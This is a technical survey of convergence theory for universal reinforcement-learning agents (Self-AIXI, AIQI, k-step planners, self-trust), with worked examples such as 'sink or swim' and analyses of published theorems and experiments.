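Wyeth gives no numbers, so let $\gamma=0.9$ and suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays on the first island. Jumping gives no reward at that step. In the water, the agent can swim, which gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, or sink, which gives 0 forever. Staying forever is worth 0.5, jumping and swimming is worth $0.9\times1=0.9$, and jumping and sinking is worth 0. The agent knows all this, so $\xi$ is the true environment.

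The agent's list has three policies. One is $\pi_S$ itself, with weight 1/2. The other two have weight 1/4 each and jump with probability 1% at every step. After a jump, one swims and the other sinks. Let $p$ be the self-model's probability of swimming after a jump. A jump is worth $0.9p$, so the agent jumps only if $p$ is above $5/9$.

With this list, $p$ is 1/2. The agent stays, so $\pi_S$ is a policy that never jumps, and a jump would rule it out, leaving the swimmer and the sinker with equal weights. Each step on the island is equally strong evidence against both, so their relative odds never change. After 500 steps the self-model gives $\pi_S$ a weight of about 99.3% and predicts the agent's behaviour on the island almost perfectly, but its estimate of a jump's value is still 0.45. In the water the agent would certainly swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0, but it never jumps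 and so never learns this.

The grain of truth holds here and the one-step gap tends to zero, but the global gap settles at 0.4. Both sides of the off-policy condition are easy to compute in the long run:

- After staying, the best policy is worth 0.9 and the self-model expects 0.5, a gap of 0.4.
- After jumping, the best policy is worth 1 and the self-model expects 0.5, a gap of 0.5.

The condition requires $0.5\le(1+\alpha)\times0.4$, so $1+\alpha$ must be at least 1.25. It must also be below $1/\gamma$, about 1.11, so the condition fails.

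For a general $p$, the gap after jumping is $1-p$, and an agent that stays can meet the condition only if $1-p<0.4/0.9$, that is, if $p>5/9$. These are exactly the values of $p$ for which the agent would not stay.

Small changes to the prior can reverse the outcome. Suppose we give 1% of the prior weight to a policy that jumps at once and swims, and scale down the rest. This policy now accounts for most of the probability of a jump at the first step, so $p$ rises to about 0.83 and the value of a jump is about 0.75. The agent jumps and swims, as the new policy predicts. The grain of truth assumption holds with either prior, so a designer cannot predict the outcome from that assumption alone.

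The agent's doubt also depends on treating a jump as evidence about itself. In the original Self-AIXI formula, which does not update on the action under consideration, $\pi_S$ would keep its weight of 1/2 after a jump. Since $\pi_S$ would swim, the agent would value a jump at $0.9\times0.75=0.675$ and would therefore jump. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that this formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, an agent that judges an action only by its effects. But the formula would not fully fix the example, because the agent would now jump while the listed policy stays, so the list would no longer contain the agent's own policy.

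### The charge of circularity

Both thresholds are $5/9$ because, when the one-step gap is zero, a lasting global gap of $c$ implies an off-policy gap of at least $c/\gamma$, which the condition rules out. In sink or swim, $c$ is 0.4, so the off-policy gap must be at least 0.44, and it is 0.5.

Wyeth's charge of circularity rests on this calculation, but the calculation alone does not prove it, because the premises of any valid theorem imply its conclusion. A premise is useful if someone can check it without already knowing the conclusion. The grain of truth can be checked this way, since a designer can establish it by building a suitable class of policies. The off-policy condition is much harder to check this way, because it concerns the same gap that the theorem is meant to bound. Checking it requires knowing how well the agent would act after each possible action according to its self-model,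 which is the hard part of the problem.

The condition requires the gap after the worst action to go to zero once the gap after the agent's own action has. The self-model must then come to expect nearly optimal behaviour after every next action, including actions the agent has never taken. In Wyeth's words, the condition encodes the knowledge that "if you jump in you will actually swim". The charge therefore seems right in substance.

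### Planning further ahead

An agent could avoid this problem in sink or swim by planning two steps instead of one. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that choose their next $k$ actions by planning and rely on the self-model only after that. Their agents use a joint mixture $\rho$, which predicts both actions and percepts. Let $Q^1_\rho$ be the ordinary action-value, with the self-model choosing every later action. For larger $k$,

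$$Q^k_\rho(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid h,a)\Big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\Big].$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $Q^k_\rho$ and plans again at the next step. With $k=1$, it makes the same kind of choice as Self-AIXI. With $k=2$, it also plans its action in the water, so a jump is worth $0.9\times\max(1,0)=0.9$, and it jumps whatever $p$ is.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why even a small $k$ might be enough in the long run. At first the agent plans $k$ steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict a $k$-step planner, planning another $k$ steps on top of its predictions amounts to planning $2k$ steps, and so on. But the self-model can learn this only in situations the agent reaches. The one-step planner in sink or swim never reaches the water, so its self-model never learns how a one-step planner behaves there.

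Their positive theorem therefore keeps the off-policy assumption. It requires that $\rho$ dominates the true process and gives every history and next action a positive probability. Let $\rho^\pi$ be $\rho$ with the agent's actual policy $\pi$ in place of its self-model. The theorem also requires that $\rho$ dominates $\rho^\pi$ and that $\rho^\pi$ dominates the true process. It restates the sensible off-policy condition for $\rho$ and defines the gap as the self-model's, $V^*_\rho-V_\rho$. This definition makes clear which policy's gap the condition concerns, which the Self-AIXI theorem left ambiguous.

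For a single agent, the conclusion is that, with a probability that tends to 1, the agent's policy is within any chosen $\delta$ of the best policy under its own beliefs, and its predictions about the future it will actually produce are within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The condition is equally strict for every $k$. Even for an agent that plans a hundred steps ahead, it compares gaps after a single action and requires $\alpha<1/\gamma-1$.

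Discounting gives a weaker guarantee that holds without the condition. The self-model affects only what happens after the first $k$ steps, which carries a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the total weight. The best plan for the first $k$ steps, followed by the actions the self-model predicts, is therefore worth at least $V^*_\rho-\gamma^k$. By the policy-improvement argument, an agent that replans at every step does at least as well. So under its own beliefs, a $k$-step planner always has a global gap of at most $\gamma^k$.

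This bound goes to zero as $k$ grows without limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a growing planning horizon and shrinking calculation errors do converge, without any off-policy condition. But planning then takes more computation. With $\gamma=0.9$, bringing $\gamma^k$ below 0.01 takes 44 steps. With two actions and two percepts per step, an exhaustive search, the kind Self-AIXI was meant to replace, would have to consider about $3\times10^{26}$ futures.

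### A counterexample for every fixed horizon

Meulemans and colleagues prove that convergence can fail for a fixed $k$, using an environment with two actions, "up" and "down". Up gives a reward of $R$ each time until the agent first presses down, and 0 after that. Down gives 0 for the first $k$ presses in a row and 1 for each further press in the same run.

Take $k=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.85$. Always pressing up is worth 0.85 and always pressing down is worth 0.9, so the best policy presses down. Suppose the self-model is nearly certain that the agent will press up at every later step. A one-step planner that considers pressing down expects to get nothing now, return to up, and get nothing from then on. It therefore presses up, as its self-model predicts. The gap is 0.05 after pressing up, but about 1 after pressing down. The off-policy condition allows the gap after pressing down to be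 at most about 1.11 times the gap after pressing up, and here it is about 20 times as large.

For a general $k$, the proof uses an $R$ between $\gamma^{k+1}$ and $\gamma^k$. Since $R$ is below $\gamma^k$, always pressing down is the best policy. A planner that starts with down expects no reward during its $k$ planned steps or at the next step, when the self-model presses up. Even if every later reward were 1, the plan would be worth only $\gamma^{k+1}$, which is less than $R$, so the planner keeps pressing up. The table gives the numbers for $\gamma=0.9$.

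| Steps planned, $k$ | Value of always pressing down | Range for $R$ | The global gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.810–0.900 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.729–0.810 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.531–0.590 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.314–0.349 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.109–0.122 | 0.012 |

The paper instead describes the loss as the planner's value tending to $R$ while the optimal agent's tends to 1. Those values come from different histories, because the optimal agent has already made the $k$ unpaid presses. From the planner's position, switching to down is worth only $\gamma^k$, so the global gap is $\gamma^k-R$. The failure is permanent for every fixed $k$, but the gap shrinks as $k$ grows.

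### Building a machine to suit

The counterexample also needs a prior that produces these beliefs. The universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, or universal machine, so Meulemans and colleagues design a suitable machine. They take a program that implements both the up-down environment and the policy "always up", make $\ell$ copies that differ only trivially, and give these copies the shortest codes. Together the copies get at least $1-2^{-\ell}$ of the weight, which is 99.8% for nine copies.

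This makes the agent nearly certain of its environment and of its habit of pressing up. But $k$ presses of down would refute all these copies as predictions of the agent's actions. Other programs would then dominate the self-model, and some of them might keep pressing down. The machine therefore also assigns a shorter code to a modified version of each remaining program, which behaves like the original until it has pressed down $k$ times in a row and then presses up forever. This code is at least $\ell-1$ bits shorter than the original's, so with nine copies the modified version gets at least 256 times the weight. Even after $k$ presses of down, the self-model assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent returning to up.

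If an agent uses one joint mixture, each hypothesis describes the agent and the environment together, so $k$ unexpected presses also refute the hypotheses that contained the right environment. The machine must then be further modified to favour versions of the remaining programs that produce the right percepts.

The resulting machine can still run every program, so it is universal. The grain of truth condition also holds, because the agent always presses up and "always up" is a short program on its list. The theorem holds for every fixed $k$, whether the programs have access to a reflective oracle, some other oracle or none. Theorem C.24 gives the result for agents that keep separate models of themselves and the world, such as Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth had pointed to Self-AIXI's failure at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof.

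The theorem refutes the conjecture of Catt and colleagues that the off-policy condition fails only in exotic classes of environments. It uses the standard class, which contains everything that a program can compute, and only the weights are unusual. The theorem would not refute a version of the conjecture that also excluded exotic priors, because it shows only that some universal machine and some computable environment lead to failure. Meulemans and colleagues write that universal mixtures do not satisfy the condition, which is a broader claim than they prove. Whether an agent would fail with an ordinary programming language remains open.

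The sink or swim example suggests that the problem does not require such extreme beliefs. In the up-down example, the self-model assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent abandoning a good plan, while in sink or swim a probability of one half is enough. However, sink or swim uses only three policies, and nobody has shown what value of $p$ a natural universal prior would give.

### Doubting the world and doubting oneself

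Wyeth compares the agent that will not jump to an AIXI agent that fears inescapable traps. Both avoid an action because of a doubt they could settle only by taking it. But the two cases are very different for a theorem about convergence to AIXI.

Suppose the agent is sure it would swim, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the water contains sharks, which would kill anyone who jumps in. A jump is again worth 0.45, so the agent stays. This time AIXI would also stay if it had the same beliefs about the water.

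| | The agent doubts itself | The agent doubts the water |
|---|---|---|
| Value it expects from jumping | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| What it does | Stays forever | Stays forever |
| Best possible value under its beliefs about the world | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Global gap under those beliefs | 0.4 | 0 |
| Loss if the water is in fact safe | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The off-policy condition holds in the shark version because the self-model expects the best available behaviour after either action, so both gaps are zero. The condition therefore does not protect against mistaken beliefs about the world, including the dogmatic priors that can trap AIXI. Accurate prediction along the agent's own path also rules out little. For any deterministic policy in any environment, Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs about the world under which that policy is optimal and which its experience never contradicts.

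More planning helps only with an agent's uncertainty about its own behavior. An agent that plans its actions in the water does not need to predict whether it would swim, but it still has to predict whether there are sharks. Occasional random actions, such as those of the exploring agents that Kim and Lee study, could resolve either uncertainty, but entering the water would be fatal if there were sharks.

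Wyeth points out that an agent's doubt about whether it will carry out its plans can be justified, and gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions and never predicts them. An agent with a self-model could learn from experience that it malfunctions there. A $k$-step planner ignores this knowledge when it chooses its next $k$ actions, so increasing $k$ protects it from unjustified self-doubt but makes it slower to respond to justified self-doubt.

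## Replacing the assumption with exploration

Meulemans and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, so a theorem that guarantees good behaviour must either assume more or change the agent. Kim and Lee change the agent so that at each step it takes a uniformly random action with a small fixed probability $\tau$, and otherwise the action it rates highest. After every history, it therefore takes each of the $|\mathcal A|$ available actions with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$. In sink or swim with $\tau=0.001$, this agent would jump by chance after about 2,000 steps on average, and would then almost certainly swim.

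Wyeth had made a related remark in 2025 about an agent whose faulty hardware sometimes replaces the action it chose. Wyeth stated, without proof, that the agent's estimated action-values converge to the true ones if the faults leave every action some fixed chance of occurring. In Kim and Lee's theorem, the agent randomizes its actions deliberately, and the theorem bounds how much value it can still lose.

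### Predicting returns instead of worlds

The main theorem concerns a new agent called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). Unlike Self-AIXI, AIQI is model-free, meaning that it learns no model of its environment or of itself. It predicts how much reward will follow each action it could take now, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. AIQI is the first model-free agent with a proof of optimality in environments this general. Q-learning and other familiar model-free methods have no such proof.

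A return that runs forever never finishes, so the agent could never check its predictions of it. AIQI instead predicts the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$:

$$z_t=\frac1M\Big\lfloor M(1-\gamma)\big(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{t+H-1}\big)\Big\rfloor.$$

With $\gamma=1/2$, $H=3$ and $M=10$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of $\tfrac12(1+0+\tfrac14)=0.625$, which rounds down to 0.6.

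AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors. Each one gives a probability to every possible value of $z_t$, given the history and the next action. AIQI averages them into a mixture $\psi$, and Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards the predictors that gave high probability to the actual returns. The estimated action-value is the mean of the mixture's prediction:

$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a).$$

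### Why returns enter the history only periodically

The merging theorem applies to a forecaster that knows every earlier term in the sequence when it predicts the next one. The agent learns each return only after $H$ steps, so the most recent returns are missing when it makes its next forecast. Suppose $H=3$ and the agent is about to act at step 10. It has seen the rewards up to step 9, so it can calculate $z_7$, but $z_8$ and $z_9$ depend on rewards that have not arrived yet. A predictor that required every past return as input could not forecast $z_{10}$.

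AIQI solves this by inserting a return only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N=3$, the predictor for step 10 uses a history that contains $z_1$, $z_4$ and $z_7$, all of which the agent knows. A second predictor, for step 11, uses $z_2$, $z_5$ and $z_8$, and a third is used for step 12. The agent therefore keeps $N$ mixtures $\psi_0,\dots,\psi_{N-1}$ and rotates through them. Self-AIXI does not need this scheme because it predicts actions and percepts, which it sees immediately.

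The grain of truth condition takes a new form here. A return depends on what the agent does over the next $H$ steps, so the correct return-predictor $\varphi^*$ depends on the agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$(\mathcal P_n,\omega_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\psi\;\longrightarrow\;\hat Q\;\longrightarrow\;\pi\;\longrightarrow\;\varphi^*.$$

Here $\mathcal P_n$ is the list of return-predictors for one position in the rotation, and $\omega_n$ gives their prior weights. The theorem assumes that each list contains the $\varphi^*$ at the end of this chain, for every environment in the class. Changing $\tau$, $H$, $M$ or $N$ changes the policy, so this condition has to hold for the exact agent in question, including its random actions. Kim and Lee point to reflective oracles as the known way to meet the condition. This is plausible because an $H$-step return involves only finitely many actions and percepts,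 so a program that can use the oracle to compute the policy and the environment can also compute the probabilities of the returns.

### From the agent's own path to hypothetical futures

The proof compares the true process with a hybrid, because AIQI does not predict percepts and so has no full forecast of the future to compare with the truth. In both processes, the real agent and the real environment generate the actions and percepts, but in the hybrid the mixture $\psi_n$ generates the returns. If $\varphi^*$ has prior weight $\omega_n(\varphi^*)$, the hybrid gives every history at least $\omega_n(\varphi^*)$ times its true probability. The hybrid therefore dominates the true process, and by the merging theorem the total variation distance between the two goes to zero with probability 1. Let $\beta$ now be any positive number. From some step on, the distance is below $\beta$ for all $N$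 mixtures at once.

So far, this guarantees accurate forecasts only on the agent's own path, but random actions extend the guarantee to other paths. With $\tau=0.001$ and two actions, the agent takes each action with probability at least 0.0005. If its forecast after one of them were off by 0.1 or more, that error alone would add at least $0.0005\times0.1=0.00005$ to its average error. So once the average error is below 0.00005, the forecast after either action is off by less than 0.1.

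The same reasoning works for several actions in a row. Consider a hypothetical future in which some other policy chooses $k$ actions, including the one whose return AIQI is predicting. Whatever those actions are, the real agent would choose them with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$, given the same percepts. The expected prediction error in that future is therefore below

$$2\beta\left(\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal A|}\right)^{-k}.$$

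With two available actions and $\tau=0.001$, the multiplier on $2\beta$ is 2,000 for a sequence of one action, 4 million for two and 8 billion for three. But it is finite for every sequence length $k$, and $\beta$ can be as small as the proof requires.

This step requires the period $N$ to be longer than $H$. At step $t$, the proof needs forecasts for hypothetical steps further ahead, and these forecasts may use only returns that the agent already knows at step $t$. A period of $H+38$ allows forecasts 38 steps ahead.

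### A chain of one-step gaps

Accurate return forecasts give accurate action-values, apart from an error of at most $1/M$ from rounding and at most $\gamma^H$ from ignoring later rewards. If every action-value is within $x$ of the truth, the highest-rated action is at most $2x$ worse than the best one. Kim and Lee allow another $2\tau$ for the random actions. The total bounds the one-step gap, both on the agent's path and in the hypothetical futures.

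Lemma 4.5 bounds the global gap by the one-step gap plus $\gamma$ times the expected global gap after $a'$, the action for which $Q^*_\mu$ exceeds $Q^\pi_\mu$ by the most. The same bound applies to the gap after $a'$, then to the gap one step later, and so on. After $L$ applications,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\le\;\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb E'\big[\delta_1(h_{<t+l})\big].$$

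Here $\delta_1$ is the one-step gap, and $\mathbb E'$ averages over futures in which the environment supplies the percepts and the agent takes the lemma's action each time. The remainder is at most $\gamma^L$ because no gap exceeds 1.

Catt and colleagues needed the sensible off-policy condition to control these futures. The chain holds without this condition because random exploration directly bounds every one-step gap in the sum.

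However, the chain has to stop after finitely many steps. In the example, each step multiplies the possible prediction error by 2,000, while discounting multiplies its weight by only 0.9. The terms therefore grow by a factor of 1,800 per step, and for any fixed $\beta$ the infinite sum would diverge. In the proof, $L$ is chosen first to make $\gamma^L$ small, and $\beta$ is then chosen small enough for that $L$. The argument applies once the predictions are that accurate.

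### The theorem in numbers

Theorem 4.6 states that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of the class. The settings must satisfy

$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\quad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad \gamma^{N-H}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two actions, the values $\tau=0.001$, $M=1000$, $H=66$ and $N=104$ suffice. The agent then needs 104 separate mixtures, each receiving one new return every 104 steps. The chain has $L=N-H+1=39$ steps, and the allowed loss of 0.1 divides as follows.

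| Source of loss | Setting | Loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the chain | $L=39$ | 0.016 |
| Ignoring rewards after $H$ steps | $H=66$ | 0.02 |
| Rounding returns | $M=1000$ | 0.02 |
| Random actions | $\tau=0.001$ | 0.02 |
| Prediction error | $\beta$, calculated below | 0.02 |

To keep the last loss at 0.02, the proof needs

$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon\tau}{20\,|\mathcal A|}\Bigg/\sum_{l=0}^{38}\left(\frac{\gamma|\mathcal A|}{\tau}\right)^{l}\approx\frac{2.5\times10^{-6}}{5\times10^{123}}=5\times10^{-130}.$$

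If the distance fell in proportion to $1/t$, reaching this accuracy would take about $2\times10^{129}$ steps. The distance can fall much faster, for example exponentially when the agent has a few hypotheses that are easy to tell apart. But the merging theorem gives no convergence rate, so Theorem 4.6 gives none either. More far-sighted agents need much greater accuracy, as these figures for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two actions show.

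| $\gamma$ | $\tau$ | $M$ | $H$ | $N$ | Required $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 | 8 | 14 | $2\times10^{-19}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 | $5\times10^{-130}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 | $5\times10^{-1683}$ |

A better proof might reduce these demands, but some of the slowness comes from the agent. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.01. The other gives nothing for the first 20 presses in a row, then 1 for each further press in the same run. With $\gamma=0.9$, always pressing the second button has a value of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so an agent that nearly always presses the first has a global gap of about 0.11. The theorem guarantees that AIQI will eventually do better than this. But if AIQI initially predicts no reward from the second button, it has to press it 21 times in a row by chance before it receives any reward from it. At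 a probability of 0.0005 per press, this takes about $2\times10^{69}$ steps on average.

An agent that deliberately tried long plans could find the reward much sooner. Kim and Lee list better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as future work. Letting $\tau$ fade to zero would remove the permanent loss of reward from random actions, but this proof would no longer work. The prediction error would have to shrink faster than $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^{39}$, which is not guaranteed.

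Fixed random exploration is also dangerous in an environment with traps. If one of two buttons is fatal, an agent with $\tau=0.001$ has less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

### Optimality under the agent's own beliefs

Theorem 4.6 compares AIQI with the best policy for the true environment, whereas the original Self-AIXI theorem made the comparison under an environment mixture $\xi$. Kim and Lee show that their result also implies that, for any mixture $\xi$ over the same class of environments, AIQI's global gap under $\xi$ settles at or below $\varepsilon$.

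The proof starts from the fact that the gap under $\xi$ is at most the weighted average of the gaps in the separate environments. The weights converge as the agent's history grows. With probability 1, AIQI's gap is eventually at most about $\varepsilon$ in every environment whose weight does not tend to zero. The total weight of the other environments tends to zero, so their effect on the average does too. AIQI does not use $\xi$, which appears only in the analysis.

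AIQI can be nearly Bayes-optimal even though it never stops exploring, because its continuing random actions lose little reward and the gap from optimality does not include the reward lost during early exploration.

### Self-AIXI with random actions

Kim and Lee use the same technique to prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if it takes a random action with probability $\tau$ and is otherwise unchanged. This version is often called $\varepsilon$-greedy, but here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss.

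The argument is simpler than the one for AIQI. If $\zeta$ dominates the exploring policy $\pi$ and $\xi$ dominates the true environment $\mu$, the joint forecast $\xi^\zeta$ merges with $\mu^\pi$. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between them. After any single action, the distance is at most $D\,|\mathcal A|/\tau$, so the estimated action-values converge to the true ones for every action, provided that $\zeta$ is updated on the action being considered. The chain of one-step gaps then applies as before.

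Because there is no rounding and no period $N$ to limit their length, the proof can use longer and longer chains as the predictions improve. The only remaining loss comes from the random actions, which make the one-step gap at most $\tau$ in the limit. The global gap is therefore at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.001$.

| | Original Self-AIXI | Self-AIXI with random actions |
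|---|---|---|
| True environment | In the environment class | In the environment class |
| The agent's policy | $\pi_S$ is in the policy class | The exploring policy is in the policy class |
| Sensible off-policy condition | Assumed | Not needed |
| Best policy it is compared with | Best under $\xi$ | Best in the true environment |
| Global gap in the limit | 0 | At most $\varepsilon$ |

The assumption in the second row is still substantial. A class of deterministic policies cannot meet it, but the oracle-computable class in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* can.

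The theorem is about a different agent from Self-AIXI, so it is consistent with the counterexample to Self-AIXI's convergence, where the agent never takes the action it needs to learn about. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the off-policy condition holds for Self-AIXI. A designer who cannot accept random actions still needs some assumption about what the agent would do after actions it never takes.

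Both this result and the one for AIQI depend on discounting that keeps the effective horizon bounded, because otherwise no fixed $H$ would cover nearly all of the return. Kim and Lee extend the AIQI theorem from geometric discounting to discount sequences that shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence.

### Learning from another agent's record

AIQI lacks the self-optimizing property that Hutter proved for AIXI. Theorem 4.10 shows that AIQI's loss can stay above $\varepsilon$ forever on histories produced by another policy, even in a class where AIXI's loss would tend to zero.

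Here is a small case of the construction in the proof. Each episode has two steps, with a reward only at the end. Going left twice gives 1, going left and then right gives 0, and going right first gives 0.2 whatever happens next. The policy that produced the record went left again only 10% of the time after starting left, so in the record starting left earned 0.1 on average and starting right earned 0.2.

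AIQI learns these averages correctly and goes right first. But the averages are for the other policy, and AIQI could earn 1 in every episode by going left twice. With $\gamma=1/2$, its global gap at the start of an episode is at least 0.175, no matter how long the record is. An agent that had learned how rewards depend on actions could plan the two steps together and would find the better choice.

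This is consistent with Theorem 4.6, which applies when AIQI produces its own history. If AIQI starts an episode with left, by choice or by chance, it can learn that it does better than the old policy on the second step. The off-policy weakness matters when a designer trains an agent on stored data before letting it act. Kim and Lee suggest studying temporal-difference learning here, which updates a prediction from later predictions instead of waiting for the whole return.

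### The experiments

Kim and Lee also tested a practical version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, which uses the same method to predict percepts and then plans by Monte Carlo tree search. They tested both on biased rock-paper-scissors, simplified poker and the four-by-four grid. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

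AIQI-CTW predicted returns over 4 steps in rock-paper-scissors, 2 in poker and 12 on the grid, and rounded them to 9, 9 and 13 levels respectively. Its exploration rate started at 99.9% and shrank by 0.01% of its current value each step until it reached a floor of 1%, after about 46,000 steps. Each AIQI-CTW run lasted 100,000 steps, and each MC-AIXI-CTW run lasted 10,000. Kim and Lee ran every experiment with eight random seeds and plotted a moving average of the reward against computing time.

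With the same computing time, AIQI-CTW outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks. It needs no search, so it can take many more steps in that time. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can also play optimally, but only with orders of magnitude more computation. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) reports the resources MC-AIXI-CTW needed for approximately optimal play, which show how restricted the later comparison was.

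| Task | Steps in Kim and Lee's test | Steps needed in 2010 | Simulations per decision in the test | Simulations needed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Simplified poker | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Four-by-four grid | 10,000 | 25,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the baseline had a hundredth of the experience and a fiftieth of the simulations, and its exploration rate was still about 95% when its learning period ended at step 5,000. The experiments therefore support the claim that AIQI-CTW is better on a small budget, but they don't show which agent would be better on a large one. The poker results also need careful averaging, because a single round wins or loses one or two units, while *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) puts the best possible average against this opponent at 1/18 of a unit per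 round.

The tests do not check the convergence theorem either. Kim and Lee set $N=H$ because they regard the longer period as a device for the proof. The chain then has only one step, and the theorem's bound on the global gap cannot fall below $\gamma$. There is also no proof that the context trees include the agent's true return-predictor.

Noah (2026) has since reimplemented both agents in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*. In that version, AIQI-CTW runs 5 to 10 times faster than MC-AIXI-CTW. This result independently supports the finding about speed, but does not cover how much reward the agents earn.

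## Stating trust in one's own future actions as a condition

A designer who rejects random exploration has to assume something about untaken actions. The sensible off-policy condition does this only indirectly, by comparing gaps. In 2025 Wyeth proposed a plainer assumption, called self-trust, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing actions the way it does now. Wyeth's theorem about self-trust was wrong, but a stricter version of the assumption works.

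### When the self-model is exactly right

Suppose the self-model $\zeta$ matches the agent's policy $\pi_S$ at every history, including histories that $\pi_S$ never reaches. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$, which is now the same as $Q^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$. The Bellman equations then give, at every history,

$$V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)=\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(hae)\big].$$

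The optimal value $V^*_\xi$ satisfies the same equation, and only one function with values between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Let $G$ be the largest gap between two such functions over all histories. The next reward is the same in both equations, so the two values at any history differ by at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap one step later. Hence $G\le\gamma G$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $G$ must be zero. An agent that improves only its next action is therefore fully optimal under $\xi$. Wyeth notes that this argument was already implicit in the reflective-oracle version of AIXI.

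In sink or swim, an exact self-model predicts that the agent would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. Jumping is therefore worth 0.9, so the agent jumps.

The agent must choose well at every history as well as predict itself well. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post from the MATS research programme, describes an agent that predicts itself correctly and still does badly. In a version with three buttons, the buttons give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent presses the middle button as long as it has never pressed another, and after any other press it presses the zero-reward button forever. Always pressing the middle button has a normalized discounted value of 0.5. Pressing the best button once has a value of only 0.1, because the agent knows it would press the zero-reward button from then on. It therefore picks the best available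 action at every step of its actual path, but gets only half the value it could.

Self-AIXI with an exact self-model cannot get stuck like this. After a forbidden press, the best button is still worth at least 0.1, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would not carry out the punishment of pressing the worthless one. Game theorists make the same distinction between a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that nobody would carry out, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires good choices after every possible history.

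### Wyeth's theorem

A Bayesian mixture is never exactly right, because it keeps some weight on other hypotheses. Wyeth therefore asks whether near-certainty is enough. The agent in the theorem uses a joint mixture $\rho$ over whole action-percept sequences and takes the action with the highest expected return under $\rho$. The hypothesis is that

$$\rho(h)\ge(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h)\quad\text{for every finite history }h.$$

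This condition is dominance with a constant close to 1, so the agent starts out almost sure that the world is $\mu$ and that its own actions follow $\pi_S$. An ordinary grain of truth allows a much smaller constant, such as $2^{-50}$. The theorem also assumes that $\mu$ is deterministic, meaning that the history and action determine the next percept.

The intended conclusion is that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ that makes $\pi_S$ lose at most $\varepsilon$ against the best policy for $\mu$. If discounting is also geometric and only one action is best under $\rho$ at each step, the loss is supposed to stay below $\varepsilon$ forever. The hypothesis is attractive because it does not mention optimal behaviour. In Wyeth's summary, "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal."

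The proof compares the agent's action-values with the optimal ones. Let $T$ be the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the discount weight. Lemma 1 says that the agent does not badly underestimate any action, and Lemma 2 that it does not badly overestimate any:

$$Q^*_\mu(h,a)-\varepsilon'-T\delta\;\le\;Q_\rho(h,a)\;\le\;Q^*_\mu(h,a)+\varepsilon'+T\delta.$$

(Wyeth prints minus signs on the right as well, which must be a slip.) If both lemmas held, the agent's preferred action would always be close to the best one. The rest of the proof adds up these small losses over the effective horizon. With Wyeth's constants, $\delta$ must be roughly 0.00001 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

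### The basin of attraction

A high initial weight helps little if learning then lowers it. Wyeth argues that self-trust has a "basin of attraction", meaning that if it starts high enough, it stays high under updating.

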